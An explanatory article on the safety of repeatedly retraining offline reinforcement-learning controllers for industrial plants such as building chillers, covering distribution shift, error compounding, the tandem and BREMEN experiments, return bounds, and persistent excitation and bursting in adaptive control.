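# Deploy, collect, retrain: the safety of repeated offline learning in industrial control

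## What the cycle is and why industry uses it

Repeated offline learning is a way to build controllers for industrial plants from records of their operation. Engineers train a controller on past records, deploy it, record what happens while it runs, and train a replacement on all the records collected so far. The plant can be a gas turbine, a boiler, a distillation column or the cooling system of a large building. The training methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions over time to maximize total numerical reward.

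Repeating the cycle makes its safety hard to judge. Each controller shapes the next set of records, so a mistake in one controller can end up in the data engineers use to build its successor. Engineers may see the mistake there and fix it, or it may not be visible at all.

### A cooling plant in the terms of reinforcement learning

Many large buildings keep cool by circulating cold water. A chiller cools the water, pumps send it round the building, fans blow warm indoor air across the cold coils, and the water carries the heat away. Colder water cools and dries the air more, but the chiller uses more energy to produce it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that ran chiller plants at two real sites, a university campus and a commercial complex. A simplified plant with only one decision, the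 temperature at which the chiller should deliver its water, is enough to explain the vocabulary.

Every five minutes the control system reads its sensors: outdoor temperature, cooling load, water flow, which machines are on. Those readings are the *state*, $s_t$ (Luo and colleagues used 50 of them). The chilled-water temperature that the controller then requests is the *action*, $a_t$. The *reward*, $r_t$, is the energy the plant uses over the next five minutes with a minus sign in front, so that less energy means more reward. A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule that maps each state to an action. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects,

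$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues did without the discount and averaged power use over a fixed look-ahead window, partly because facility managers find a window easier to understand. $J(\pi)$ stands for the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average. The *action value*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Many training methods estimate action values and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Others learn a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and try out policies inside it.

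The *behaviour policy* is whatever was running the plant when the records were collected. Before any policy has been trained, in most chiller plants this is a set of hand-written rules called the sequence of operations, but it can also be a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) reports that human operators still run most start-ups, shutdowns and changes of product grade in process plants, even where routine operation is automatic.

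Suppose the old rules always set the water temperature between 5 and 7 °C. The records contain no direct evidence about 9 °C, which lies outside the *support* of the data, the set of situations and actions that occur in the data often enough to learn from. A dynamics model or value estimate will still return a number for 9 °C, but the number may be badly wrong. This is called *extrapolation error*. Optimisation makes it worse, because a search for the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose value is overestimated. The underlying mismatch between the data and the situations a new policy brings about is called distribution shift. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists it as a key challenge of learning from fixed data.

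### The cycle, stated exactly

Let $D_0$ be the logs that the original behaviour policy left behind. Then for each round $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$

$$\pi_k=\mathrm{Train}(D_k),\qquad B_k=\text{records of the plant under }\pi_k,\qquad D_{k+1}=D_k\cup B_k .$$

Engineers train policy $k$ on dataset $k$, run it unchanged for the whole round, and add its records to dataset $k$ to form dataset $k+1$. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes nearly the same loop, in which the old controller's logs train $\pi_0$, the data from $\pi_0$ train $\pi_1$, and so on. Its pseudocode trains each policy on only the latest batch, though a footnote allows any mix of earlier experience. Keeping all the data is more common.

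"Unchanged" means that the rule for choosing actions stays the same, though the actions themselves may vary. The controller of Luo and colleagues sometimes tried an exploratory setting instead of the one it rated best, but its policy was still fixed as long as its estimates and its method of exploring stayed the same. Each day yielded around 300 records, and the team retrained the model daily. During the trials, the learned controller also alternated day by day with the conventional rules, so the plant's history soon contained data from more than one policy. This is normal in the cycle. After a few rounds, the behaviour policy behind $D_k$ is a mixture that includes earlier versions of the controller engineers are trying to improve.

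### Why plants learn from records, and why more than once

The most obvious reason to learn offline is that trial and error can break a working plant. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) write in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, a paper from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, that "we do not know beforehand how a particular learning algorithm will behave". Finding out on an expensive turbine is costly. They add that industrial work therefore tends to focus less on exploration and more on learning from existing batches of data.

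A good simulator would remove much of the problem, but there usually isn't one. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues name data-centre cooling plants among the systems too complex to model properly. *HOFLON* (2025), a study of start-ups and grade changes, calls realistic simulation a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process plants. For buildings, the obstacle is more often cost. Physics-based models exist, but Luo and colleagues found the effort of making one hard to justify for an older building, and they had no accurate simulator of their plants. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a research factory, names offline learning as a next step because it would reduce dependence on detailed simulators.

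Most modern plants already log their sensors and setpoints, so these records cost nothing extra to produce. Offline learning can train a capable controller from them. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent from such a controller over 2,000 hours of experiments in a production data centre, with no breach of safety or operating constraints.

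Even if one round works, there are reasons to repeat the cycle, partly because new data arrive anyway. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, 2024, all at Siemens) describes offline learning in many industrial settings as iterative because running a policy on the system produces new recordings, which it would be odd to throw away. The first dataset is also often narrow. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of history from a deterministic rule set, in which many actions never varied, and they came to prefer the data their own controller generated. Plants also age, so a policy fitted to a chiller's data from last year may suit it less well now.

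Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, go further and claim that real-world problems "never amount to a single policy update". That is too strong for industry. Their own examples are dialogue systems, crop management and drug treatment, and a plant with varied logs and stable equipment might do well with one round. They are right, though, that judging a policy only by its performance in the coming round ignores its effect on the quality of the next batch of data. A very cautious policy can score very well by that measure while producing data from which engineers learn almost nothing.

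### What the cycle is not

In *online* reinforcement learning the policy changes while it interacts with the plant, often after every few measurements. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure called *deployment efficiency*, based on the number of distinct policies a method uses to collect data. If $I$ policies each gather $B$ records, the method collects $I \times B$ records in total, but its deployment efficiency depends only on $I$, and fewer policies are better. Soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, uses 100,000 to a million policies on the usual simulated robots, while single-round offline learning uses one. The cycle falls between these, and in simulation Matsushima and colleagues went from a random policy to a competent one in five to ten deployments.

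Because the cycle deploys few policies, people can inspect each one before it controls the plant. Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main attraction of separating training from operation. The drawback is that mistakes are corrected slowly. An online learner that overrates 9 °C water will try it, get a poor reward and revise its estimate within the hour. In the cycle, the policy keeps making the same mistake until the round ends, unless an operator or a safeguard intervenes.

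*Adaptive control*, an older branch of control engineering, also relearns after deployment, but its classic form adjusts the controller continuously as measurements come in, so there is never a fixed policy to inspect. Some recent building controllers learn continuously too. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating and cooling system that does this on a device inside the building. The paper presents continuous learning as an alternative to the "collect-train-deploy-retrain pattern", which it criticises for its accumulating maintenance burden. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems, mostly in health and education, that combine the two approaches by learning online during each deployment and offline between deployments.

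The method most easily confused with the cycle is imitation learning with an expert on call. In DAgger, the best-known version, the learner acts, and an expert then labels the situations it got into with the action the expert would have taken. The dataset grows each round, as $D_k$ does, but each new record includes the expert's action. The cooling plant's log holds only the temperature the policy chose and the energy use that followed, so it doesn't show whether another temperature, such as 7 °C, would have been better. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues studied a hybrid in which a teacher annotates data from a growing batch, but results from such set-ups don't carry over to a plant where no one supplies the annotations.

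### A short history of the names

The literature on the cycle is scattered because almost every group has given it a new name. "Semi-batch" dates back to at least 1994, when Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, analysed a version of the Q-learning algorithm that saves up its changes for several steps before applying them. They used this version in a convergence proof that had nothing to do with deploying policies. Matsushima and colleagues later cited the paper as a forerunner and used the word for methods that alternate large batches of data with full policy updates. In 2001, Wang and Dietterich, in *Stabilizing Value Function Approximation with the BFBP Algorithm*, called their alternation of exploring and fitting "incremental-batch".

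*Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) helped to establish the term "batch" for learning from a recorded set of entries, each containing a state, action, reward and next state. The term left open whether more data would be collected later, so a 2012 survey chapter by Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller separated "pure" batch learning, which uses one fixed batch, from "growing batch" learning. "Growing batch" is the most common older name for the cycle. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used "offline" for the pure case to end the confusion. This only partly worked, and a 2026 thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, still warns that "batch" may mean either.

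Laroche and Tachet des Combes call the growing-batch setting "multi-batch". Su, Lee and colleagues (2021) use the term "deployment constrained" learning in *MUSBO*. Najib and colleagues prefer "iterative batch", partly because they consider the exploration in earlier growing-batch work too free for plants with safety constraints. The robotics paper *RL-100* (2025) uses "iterative offline RL" and describes the loop as a "virtuous cycle", in which better policies gather better data, which then train better policies. The definition of the loop does not guarantee this improvement.

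### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on the cycle use "safe" for at least three different properties, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A plant engineer who calls a controller safe usually means that physical quantities such as pressure, temperature and humidity stay within their permitted ranges. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on actions, which the controller could guarantee because it chose the actions itself. They had another 24 on measured quantities, which depend on how the plant responds. For these, the controller could only discard actions that a learned model predicted would cause a violation, so errors in the model could make the filter wrong too. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that logs are a poor source for learning about violations because they contain few of them.

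In a second sense, a policy is safe if it performs at least as well as some baseline, typically the controller it replaces: $J(\pi_k)\ge J(\pi_{\text{base}})$. Owners often require a threshold like this before they let a learned policy control the plant.

Statisticians and theorists mean something else again, a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, for example

$$\Pr\big[\,J(\pi_k)\ge J(\pi_{\text{base}})\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta ,$$

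where $\delta$ is a small permitted risk of failure and the probability runs over the chance variation in the data. The guarantee describes the procedure that produced the policy, under that procedure's assumptions. One can write a similar statement about physical limits, but it would be a different statement and would need its own proof. Matsushima and colleagues observe that safety methods often lose their guarantees in practice once neural networks are involved, which is why they want people to validate every policy before it runs.

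The cooling plant shows how much these properties differ. In this example, which uses invented figures, the building's managers require chilled water between 5 and 9 °C and indoor humidity below 60 per cent. Under the old rules, the plant uses 10 megawatt-hours on a typical summer day.

A policy that always sets the temperature to 5 °C keeps the air cool and dry and never breaks a limit. It also uses 11 megawatt-hours, so it performs worse than the baseline. A second policy sets the temperature to 9 °C most of the time and uses only 9 megawatt-hours, much better than the old rules. But on muggy afternoons the coils no longer dry the air enough, and humidity climbs past 60 per cent. The return doesn't reflect this because the reward measures only energy. Engineers might have a valid 95 per cent guarantee that this policy beats the baseline on energy while the humidity is still too high.

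Another policy sets 8 °C on dry days and 6 °C on humid ones. It stays inside every limit and beats the baseline, using 9.5 megawatt-hours, but nobody can prove this when deciding whether to deploy it. The old rules rarely set 8 °C, so the records contain only a handful of comparable days, too few to rule out at 95 per cent confidence that the policy is worse than the one it replaces.

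## When a new round corrects errors and when it compounds them

A wrong estimate for a setting outside the support, such as 9 °C water in the example plant, is harmless until the controller acts on it. Training makes the controller far more likely to act on such an estimate than it would be by chance.

### How training finds the errors

Suppose the controller sets pump and fan speeds as well as water temperature, and that twenty combinations of these settings never occur in the log. On a typical summer day, each would use 10.5 megawatt-hours, compared with 10 under the old rules. The model's estimate for each combination is equally likely to be 1 megawatt-hour too high or too low, independently of the others, so the estimates are right on average. But training picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use. The chance that all twenty estimates are too high is about one in a million,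 so at least one combination almost certainly has a predicted use of 9.5, and training selects it. The engineers expect to save half a megawatt-hour a day, but energy use rises by that amount. In a real model, similar settings tend to have similar errors, which lowers the chance that at least one estimate is too low, but training still favours settings whose energy use the model underestimates.

Methods that learn action values can also spread an error to actions the log covers well. A standard update is

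$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a').$$

The reward comes from the log. The second term is the learner's own estimate of the best it can do next, and the maximum runs over all actions, including those the plant never took. If the estimate for 9 °C at two o'clock is too high, the update passes the excess on to the estimate for whatever the plant did at five to two, even if that was an ordinary 6 °C. Repeated updates carry the error back to earlier times in the day. Training estimates on other estimates is called bootstrapping. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives this spread of errors as a reason for keeping new policies close to actions in the data. In *OVOGO*, a study of robot policies, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) build their update targets only from actions the robot carried out.

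Similarly, a policy trained inside a learned dynamics model learns to go wherever the model's errors favour it. Matsushima and colleagues trained several methods on 50,000 recorded steps of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy that produced the records scored about 4,100, and plain imitation of it scored 4,230. ME-TRPO, which improves a policy inside a set of learned models without keeping it close to the recorded behaviour, scored −73.

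Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a Siemens study, that such policies may seem to perform well in training but then perform badly on the real system.

### Errors within a run and errors between rounds

An error can grow within a single run, before any retraining. For example, a controller might choose a setpoint of 9 °C on a muggy afternoon because its model predicts 58 per cent humidity, when the actual humidity reaches 61. The old rules kept the building below 60, so the log contains few hours like this one. The controller therefore makes its next decision using worse estimates, and that decision may move the building into conditions the log covers even less.

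In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared two agents in a simulated maze. One learned by moving around the maze. The other learned offline from the first agent's complete history and then failed the task. The researchers counted how often each place along the agents' final routes appeared in the training data. The median was 650 visits for the agent that collected the data and 54.5 for the offline agent. The offline agent drifted into places it knew little about, where its predictions were worse. It sometimes returned to familiar places but then left them again. Errors are easier to recover from in a cooling plant than in a maze, since a cool night may dry the building out regardless of what the controller did.

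Errors grow between rounds through the dataset. Suppose each new policy imitates the latest batch of records and runs the plant 0.2 °C warmer than the policy it copies. The tenth copy then runs it 2 °C warmer than the original did, though no single retraining introduced a noticeable error. An error can also persist without growing, because nothing in the new data contradicts it. Restarting the plant in a familiar state ends a bad run, but it doesn't remove an error that comes from the data.

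### The tandem experiments

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much it matters that a learner sees the results of its own actions. They trained two learners side by side on Atari video games. The learners were identical except for the random numbers that initialised their networks. The active learner chose the moves, while the passive learner trained on the same records in the same order and played only when the researchers tested it.

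The active learner became competent and the passive one generally did not, and this pattern held across 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two learners rated different moves highest in more than three quarters of the situations in the data, on average. In about 12 games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some action values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

To test whether bootstrapping caused the passive learner's failures, the researchers trained it on update targets computed by the active learner. The overestimates disappeared, but the passive learner still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem without causing it. The better explanation is that a neural network extrapolates wrongly to actions the active learner rarely took. When the active learner made more random moves, the passive one came closer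 to matching it. Extra training on the same records made the passive learner worse.

A variant called the forked tandem is closer to the deploy-and-retrain cycle. The researchers stopped training a learner partway, froze its policy, and let the frozen policy generate data. A copy with identical weights kept training on that data. Although the copy started from a good policy and learned from that policy's own data, it deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games. The same happened when the copy only estimated how well the frozen policy was doing and then acted on those estimates. It learned the values of common actions accurately but misjudged rare ones, and a few misjudged actions were enough to ruin its play.

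So a good policy and a large log of its operation don't guarantee that the next policy will be good. The experiments used an ordinary online algorithm without the restraints that offline methods add, and a plant engineer would be unlikely to retrain that way. Still, they show that retraining can do damage even when the deployed policy has no fault and the plant hasn't changed.

In the same experiments, the gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the training data came from the passive learner's own play, and it vanished at 50 per cent.

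Chen and colleagues found much the same on 31 simulated tasks, using policies trained inside learned dynamics models. Adding about 10 per cent self-generated data restored the offline agent's performance. A version that collected data only when its model's predictions became unusually poor needed under 6 per cent on average. The agent that used 10 per cent collected 2,000 steps of data for every 20,000 steps of a million-step run, which required 50 separate collections, each with an updated policy. A plant that retrains daily could do that within two months, but one that retrains yearly would need 50 years.

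Training only on the later, more expert half of the active agent's history made the offline agent worse. This is a concern for repeated retraining, because later batches come from better policies and may cover a narrower range of states and actions.

### The case for self-correction

The optimistic view of the cycle is that deployment exposes mistakes and the next round removes them. Set out in steps, the argument is:

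1. The policy acts on its error.
2. The log records what happened.
3. Retraining gives those records enough weight to change the estimate.
4. The plant can afford the mistake for as long as the round lasts.

If all four hold, the error should not survive the next retraining. On the cooling plant each of them can fail.

When the model overrates a setting, the controller tries it and the new data can correct the error. If the model wrongly rates 9 °C as best, the controller sets 9 °C and the meters record the result. An underrated setting can go uncorrected because the controller doesn't try it. Suppose 8 °C on dry days would bring the plant's use down to 9.5 megawatt-hours, but the model predicts 10.3. The controller stays at 6 °C and the plant uses 10, as predicted. Each round adds thousands of records of 6 °C and none of 8 °C, so after twenty rounds the estimate for 8 °C may be as wrong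 as at the start, and nobody has reason to suspect it. Ostrovski and colleagues say that exploitation corrects overestimates and exploration corrects underestimates, so a controller that always takes its highest-rated action gets corrections only for its overestimates.

Caution makes this worse. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservatism, which treats actions outside the data pessimistically, as the dominant principle of offline reinforcement learning. That makes sense if engineers will deploy one policy and never retrain it, because no later round will correct a mistake. In a repeated cycle, the same pessimism protects the building from 9 °C but also keeps the controller from ever collecting data at 8 °C.

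Each round may correct only one overrated setting. If the model overrates 9, 10 and 11 °C, a round at 11 °C corrects that estimate, but the next policy may move to 10 °C, which the model also overrates. This matters because the cycle has few rounds. For some problems, theorists have proved a minimum number of deployments, which a later section covers.

The log may also fail to capture the harm. Warmer water saves chiller energy at once, while humidity builds up over hours. If the reward counts only energy, a muggy day at 9 °C is recorded as a success, and retraining strengthens the error by raising the estimated value of 9 °C. Human intervention can hide the harm too. An operator who sees 62 per cent humidity and forces the water down to 6 °C is right to do so, but the log then contains only the start of the humidity problem. If it stores the temperature the policy requested instead of the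 one the chiller delivered, the retrained model will associate 9 °C with the dry air that 6 °C produced.

Even when the log captures the harm, it may contain very few examples. A year of five-minute readings produces about 105,000 records, and a 30-day round adds 8,640, or 8 per cent of the new dataset. If 9 °C fails only on three muggy afternoons of six hours each, only 216 records show the failure, 0.2 per cent of the dataset. Those records would be enough for a lookup table, because they would be the only entries for that situation. A neural network fits all the records with the same weights, and it can reach a low average error while getting 0.2 per cent of them wrong. The shares that helped in the tandem experiments were many times larger. Figures from Atari games don't carry over to chillers, but they suggest that engineers may need to sample the newest records more often than uniform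 sampling would.

Finally, the plant has to withstand the policy's errors until the next round can correct them. The policy stays fixed for the whole round, so it can repeat an error every humid afternoon for a month. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller daily, which limits the damage to about a day. An office building can tolerate a few humid afternoons, but a single bad setting may destroy a turbine before the policy can be retrained.

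### BREMEN: five to ten deployments in simulation

The earliest extensive test of the cycle with neural networks is the 2020 study by Matsushima and colleagues. Their algorithm, BREMEN (Behavior-Regularized Model-Ensemble), starts from a random policy and repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy for 100,000 or 200,000 time steps and add the records to the dataset.
2. Train five dynamics models on all the records collected so far, each to predict the next state with the smallest squared error.
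3. Train a network to imitate the deployed policy, using only the latest batch.
4. Discard the old policy network and restart from this imitation, with random variation around its actions.
5. Improve the policy in thousands of small updates on imagined runs, drawing one of the five models at random at every time step.

Each update must keep the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how differently they choose actions, below a limit $\delta$.

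The distinctive step is restarting the policy from an imitation of the latest data. The models are most reliable near the behaviour in their training data, so a policy that starts there has less opportunity to exploit their errors. The imitation also copies the last policy's mistakes. But by then the models have been trained on the consequences of those mistakes, so the updates that follow can correct them, which imitation alone could not do.

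The researchers tested BREMEN on four simulated robots, with five deployments for Ant and HalfCheetah and ten for Hopper and Walker2d. It learned successful policies on all four. When they replaced the return to imitation with an explicit penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, the policies strayed further from the last deployed one. Staying close to the recorded behaviour can lower scores, though. On a fixed dataset of purely random actions by the Ant robot, BREMEN scored 905, while ME-TRPO, which has no such constraint, scored 2,221.

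For comparison, the team reapplied two existing offline methods, BCQ and BRAC, after every deployment. BCQ samples its actions from a learned imitation of the behaviour policy, and BRAC penalises differences from that policy. Both often made little or no progress, as did soft actor-critic when the team restricted it to the same few deployments.

Lack of data could explain much of the failure in this experiment, so the results don't establish that repeating offline learning compounds its errors. Developers had tuned BCQ and BRAC mostly on datasets of a million records, whereas the first batch here was much smaller and came from a random policy. Even without repetition, on a fixed set of 50,000 HalfCheetah records, BCQ scored 1,319 and BRAC −597, both far below plain imitation.

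BREMEN's success also does not show that a plant could do the same. A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without damage, and no plant owner would let a random policy run the first round. The researchers added random noise to the actions during data collection and found that it notably improved results, so the policies did some exploration that a purely greedy controller would not.

### What the return bound guarantees

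To explain why staying close to the data should help, Matsushima and colleagues use a bound from earlier work by Janner and colleagues. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's true return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return inside the learned model. Then

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)-S,\qquad S=\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\gamma\,\frac{\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+2\epsilon_\pi\right).$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The model error $\epsilon_m$ measures how far the model's predictions differ from the truth under the behaviour policy, and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy differs from the behaviour policy in the worst state. Both are total variation distances, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so they lie between 0 and 1. The bound guarantees a real improvement only if the improvement measured in the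 model exceeds the amount subtracted, $S$, called the slack.

Multiplying out the first term of $S$ puts $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator. The square comes from compounding within a run. An error of $\epsilon$ at every step can shift the distribution of states by up to $t\epsilon$ after $t$ steps. Discounting and adding up those shifts gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,t\,\epsilon=\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

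Now take a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, and errors of only 0.01 each:

$$S=\frac{2}{0.01}\left(0.99\times\frac{0.03}{0.01}+0.02\right)=200\times 2.99=598.$$

The largest possible return is $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so a policy with a perfect score in the model is guaranteed a return of at least −498. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can score below zero, so this guarantee is uninformative. Reducing the slack to 10 would require both errors to be about 0.00017.

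The study's own addition is a limit on $\epsilon_\pi$ for an idealised version of BREMEN. After $T$ updates of size $\delta$,

$$\epsilon_\pi\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\epsilon_\beta+\tfrac14\log 2\pi}\;+\;T\sqrt{\tfrac12\delta},$$

where $\epsilon_\beta$ reflects the imitation error. For the Ant robot the researchers used 2,000 updates and a $\delta$ of 0.05, which makes the last term about 316. Since the distance can never exceed 1, this limits nothing. BREMEN's policies did stay close to the data, but the evidence for that is the measured divergence.

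The bound still shows which errors matter and why long horizons are dangerous. It assumes the worst case, in which every small deviation pushes the system further off course and nothing brings it back. Many plants settle by themselves, and for them the real loss may be far smaller, though an engineer can't tell this from the formula.

### Repeated training since 2025

Newer experiments, mostly on robots and language models, help separate the effect of repetition from that of the learning rule. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of drift in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They saved the answers a language model wrote during reinforcement learning, then went back to the original model and repeated the same updates on those answers in the same order. With perfectly reproducible arithmetic, this would recreate the first run. Instead, the share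 of mathematics problems solved at the first attempt rose for a while, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. A standard correction for the mismatch between the two models delayed the sharp drop until after about step 600.

They say this happens because the update compares each answer with the average reward. While the model being trained is identical to the one that wrote the answers, subtracting the average has no net effect. Once the two differ slightly, the subtraction pushes the trained model away from the recorded one, so the gap widens at each step. Plain imitation of the same answers, right and wrong alike, pulled the models back together and followed the original learning curve to within about one percentage point on four tests. When the researchers fed in the batches in reverse order, the score rose from 57 to 70 per cent, then fell back to 57 as training reached the early answers.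 Imitation is stable, but the model ends up matching the last batch, so a controller retrained this way keeps the last policy's faults along with its skills.

Retraining on data from a system's own past interactions can also improve performance. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) ran soft actor-critic for about a million steps on simulated tasks, then trained an offline method on the accumulated records. On a task with a robotic hand and a hammer, the score rose from 39 to 180, where 100 is soft actor-critic's score after 1.5 million steps. The benefit depended strongly on the task. Unstable policies produced poor data, the offline method sometimes overfitted, and the results of fine-tuning with further interaction were mostly disappointing.

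Yang and colleagues ran three full rounds on ten simulated two-armed tasks, adding 1,000 new attempts between rounds. Their method and RECAP, introduced in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), both improved as the data grew. Imitating only the successful attempts can still reduce performance. In a single round, it lowered the success rate on these tasks from 60.7 to 54.1 per cent, though it raised the rate on another benchmark from 71.4 to 75.1.

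Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) ran the longest series in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, with 10 to 20 rounds of 200 attempts on six simulated tasks. Imitating all attempts did worst, because the policy also copied its failures. Imitating only the successes helped at first and then levelled off. Methods that estimated action values kept improving for longer, because they could learn which actions in a failed attempt had been worth taking.

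Improvement depended on how the policy used those values. One version trained the policy directly to favour highly rated actions. It usually started out stronger, but after all the rounds it had improved on none of the six tasks. The other version improved substantially. It trained the policy only to imitate the records, had it propose several actions at each step, and carried out the one with the highest estimated value. Because the proposed actions all come from an imitation of recorded behaviour, this method is less likely to select one far outside the data. On a real robot arm that had to hang a roll of tape on a hook, three rounds of 30 attempts raised the success rate by 30 per cent, while imitating the successes brought no improvement.

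These conditions favour self-correction. A dropped roll of tape does almost no harm, and the log immediately records the attempt as a failure. The value-based policies also succeeded in more varied ways than the imitation policies, so their records covered a wider range of behaviour. Adding a little smooth random noise to the robots' movements during data collection improved the results further.

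## How good control can make the data less informative

The added noise helped those robots because it showed how outcomes depend on actions. An industrial controller, by contrast, usually has to keep temperatures and pressures steady. The better it does this, the less information its records contain about any other setting, however long the log is.

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in a large Google data centre that shows how much this can matter. The researchers used a controller that plans ahead with a learned linear model. They trained the same kind of model on three datasets and let each version control a server floor for about a day. The first dataset came from three hours in which fans and valves moved at random within a safe range. The second was a week of records from the existing controllers, 56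 times as much data. The third came from three hours under a controller that always applied the settings that were best according to its current model.

When temperature and pressure were close to target, the average cost of fan power and water, in arbitrary units, was 110 for the model trained on random variation, 118 for the one trained on the week of history, and 140 for the one trained on the self-optimising controller's data. Conditions differed somewhat between the days, but the models ranked in the same order in all four combinations of water temperature and server load that Lazic and colleagues compared.

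The existing controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed amount warmer than the water entering it. A model can predict such records well by learning that fixed difference, or by predicting that nothing will change, without learning what a valve does. The result of 140 is more worrying for repeated retraining, though it rests on only three hours of data. A policy that always picks its highest-rated action collects data the same way.

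### Persistent excitation

In control engineering, *excitation* is variation that reveals how a plant responds. An input is *persistently exciting* if, in every time window of some fixed length, it moves the plant enough to determine every unknown in the model.

The control theorist Brian Anderson used a very simple plant to show what happens without it:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}+c\,y=b\,u .$$

Here $u$ is the input, such as heater power, and $y$ is the measured output, such as a temperature. The constant $b$ is the strength of the plant's response to the input, and $c$ is the rate at which it settles by itself. Both equal 1, but the engineers don't know that and must estimate them. If $w=(u,-y)$ collects the measured signals and $\theta=(b,c)$ the unknowns, the plant equation becomes $dy/dt=w^{\mathsf T}\theta$. Persistent excitation then requires a window length $T$ and a number $\delta>0$ such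 that

$$\int_{t}^{t+T} w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau\ \succeq\ \delta I\qquad\text{for every } t .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the inequality means that every eigenvalue of the matrix on the left is at least $\delta$. Each eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about one combination of errors in $b$ and $c$. If an eigenvalue is zero, the estimates can be wrong in that combination without affecting the predictions.

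Suppose the plant sits at $u=y=1$. The matrix is then

$$T\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $2T$ and 0. A longer window raises $2T$, but the other eigenvalue stays at zero. It belongs to the direction in which both estimates rise or fall by the same amount. In steady operation $bu=cy$, so the records fix only the ratio $b/c$. More of them determine that ratio more precisely and give no information about the size of either number.

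Moving the plant to $u=1.2$ and waiting for it to settle gives the same ratio. The useful information is in the transition, because the speed at which $y$ settles depends on $c$. A small oscillation in the input, $u=1+0.1\sin t$, raises the zero eigenvalue to about 0.00125 per unit of time, compared with about 2 for the other, so the missing information does accumulate, but very slowly.

### Bursting

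An adaptive controller, which updates its estimates continuously, can run well for days, suddenly become unstable, and then recover by itself. Researchers call this *bursting*, and Anderson's plant is enough to explain it.

The controller applies $u=-ky$ plus a constant that sets the operating level. Substituting this into the plant equation shows that a deviation from that level is proportional to $e^{pt}$, where $p=-(c+bk)$ is the *pole*. Deviations die out if the pole is negative and grow if it is positive. The designers want a pole at −5, so the controller uses the current estimates to set its gain to $k=(5-\hat c)/\hat b$. With correct estimates, the gain is 4.

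While the plant runs steadily, small disturbances and sensor errors make the two estimates drift. The data keep their ratio at 1, but both can still rise or fall together. If both equal $m$, the true pole is $-5/m$.

| Value of both estimates | Computed gain | True pole |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 4 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −10 |
| −0.5 | −11 | +10 |

For any positive estimate, the plant stays stable and its operators see nothing wrong. At −0.5, the computed gain is −11 and the pole is at +10, so a deviation grows about 22,000-fold in one unit of time. An estimate that drifts gradually would cause trouble even sooner, because it has to pass through zero, where the gain formula divides by zero, and just below zero deviations grow even faster.

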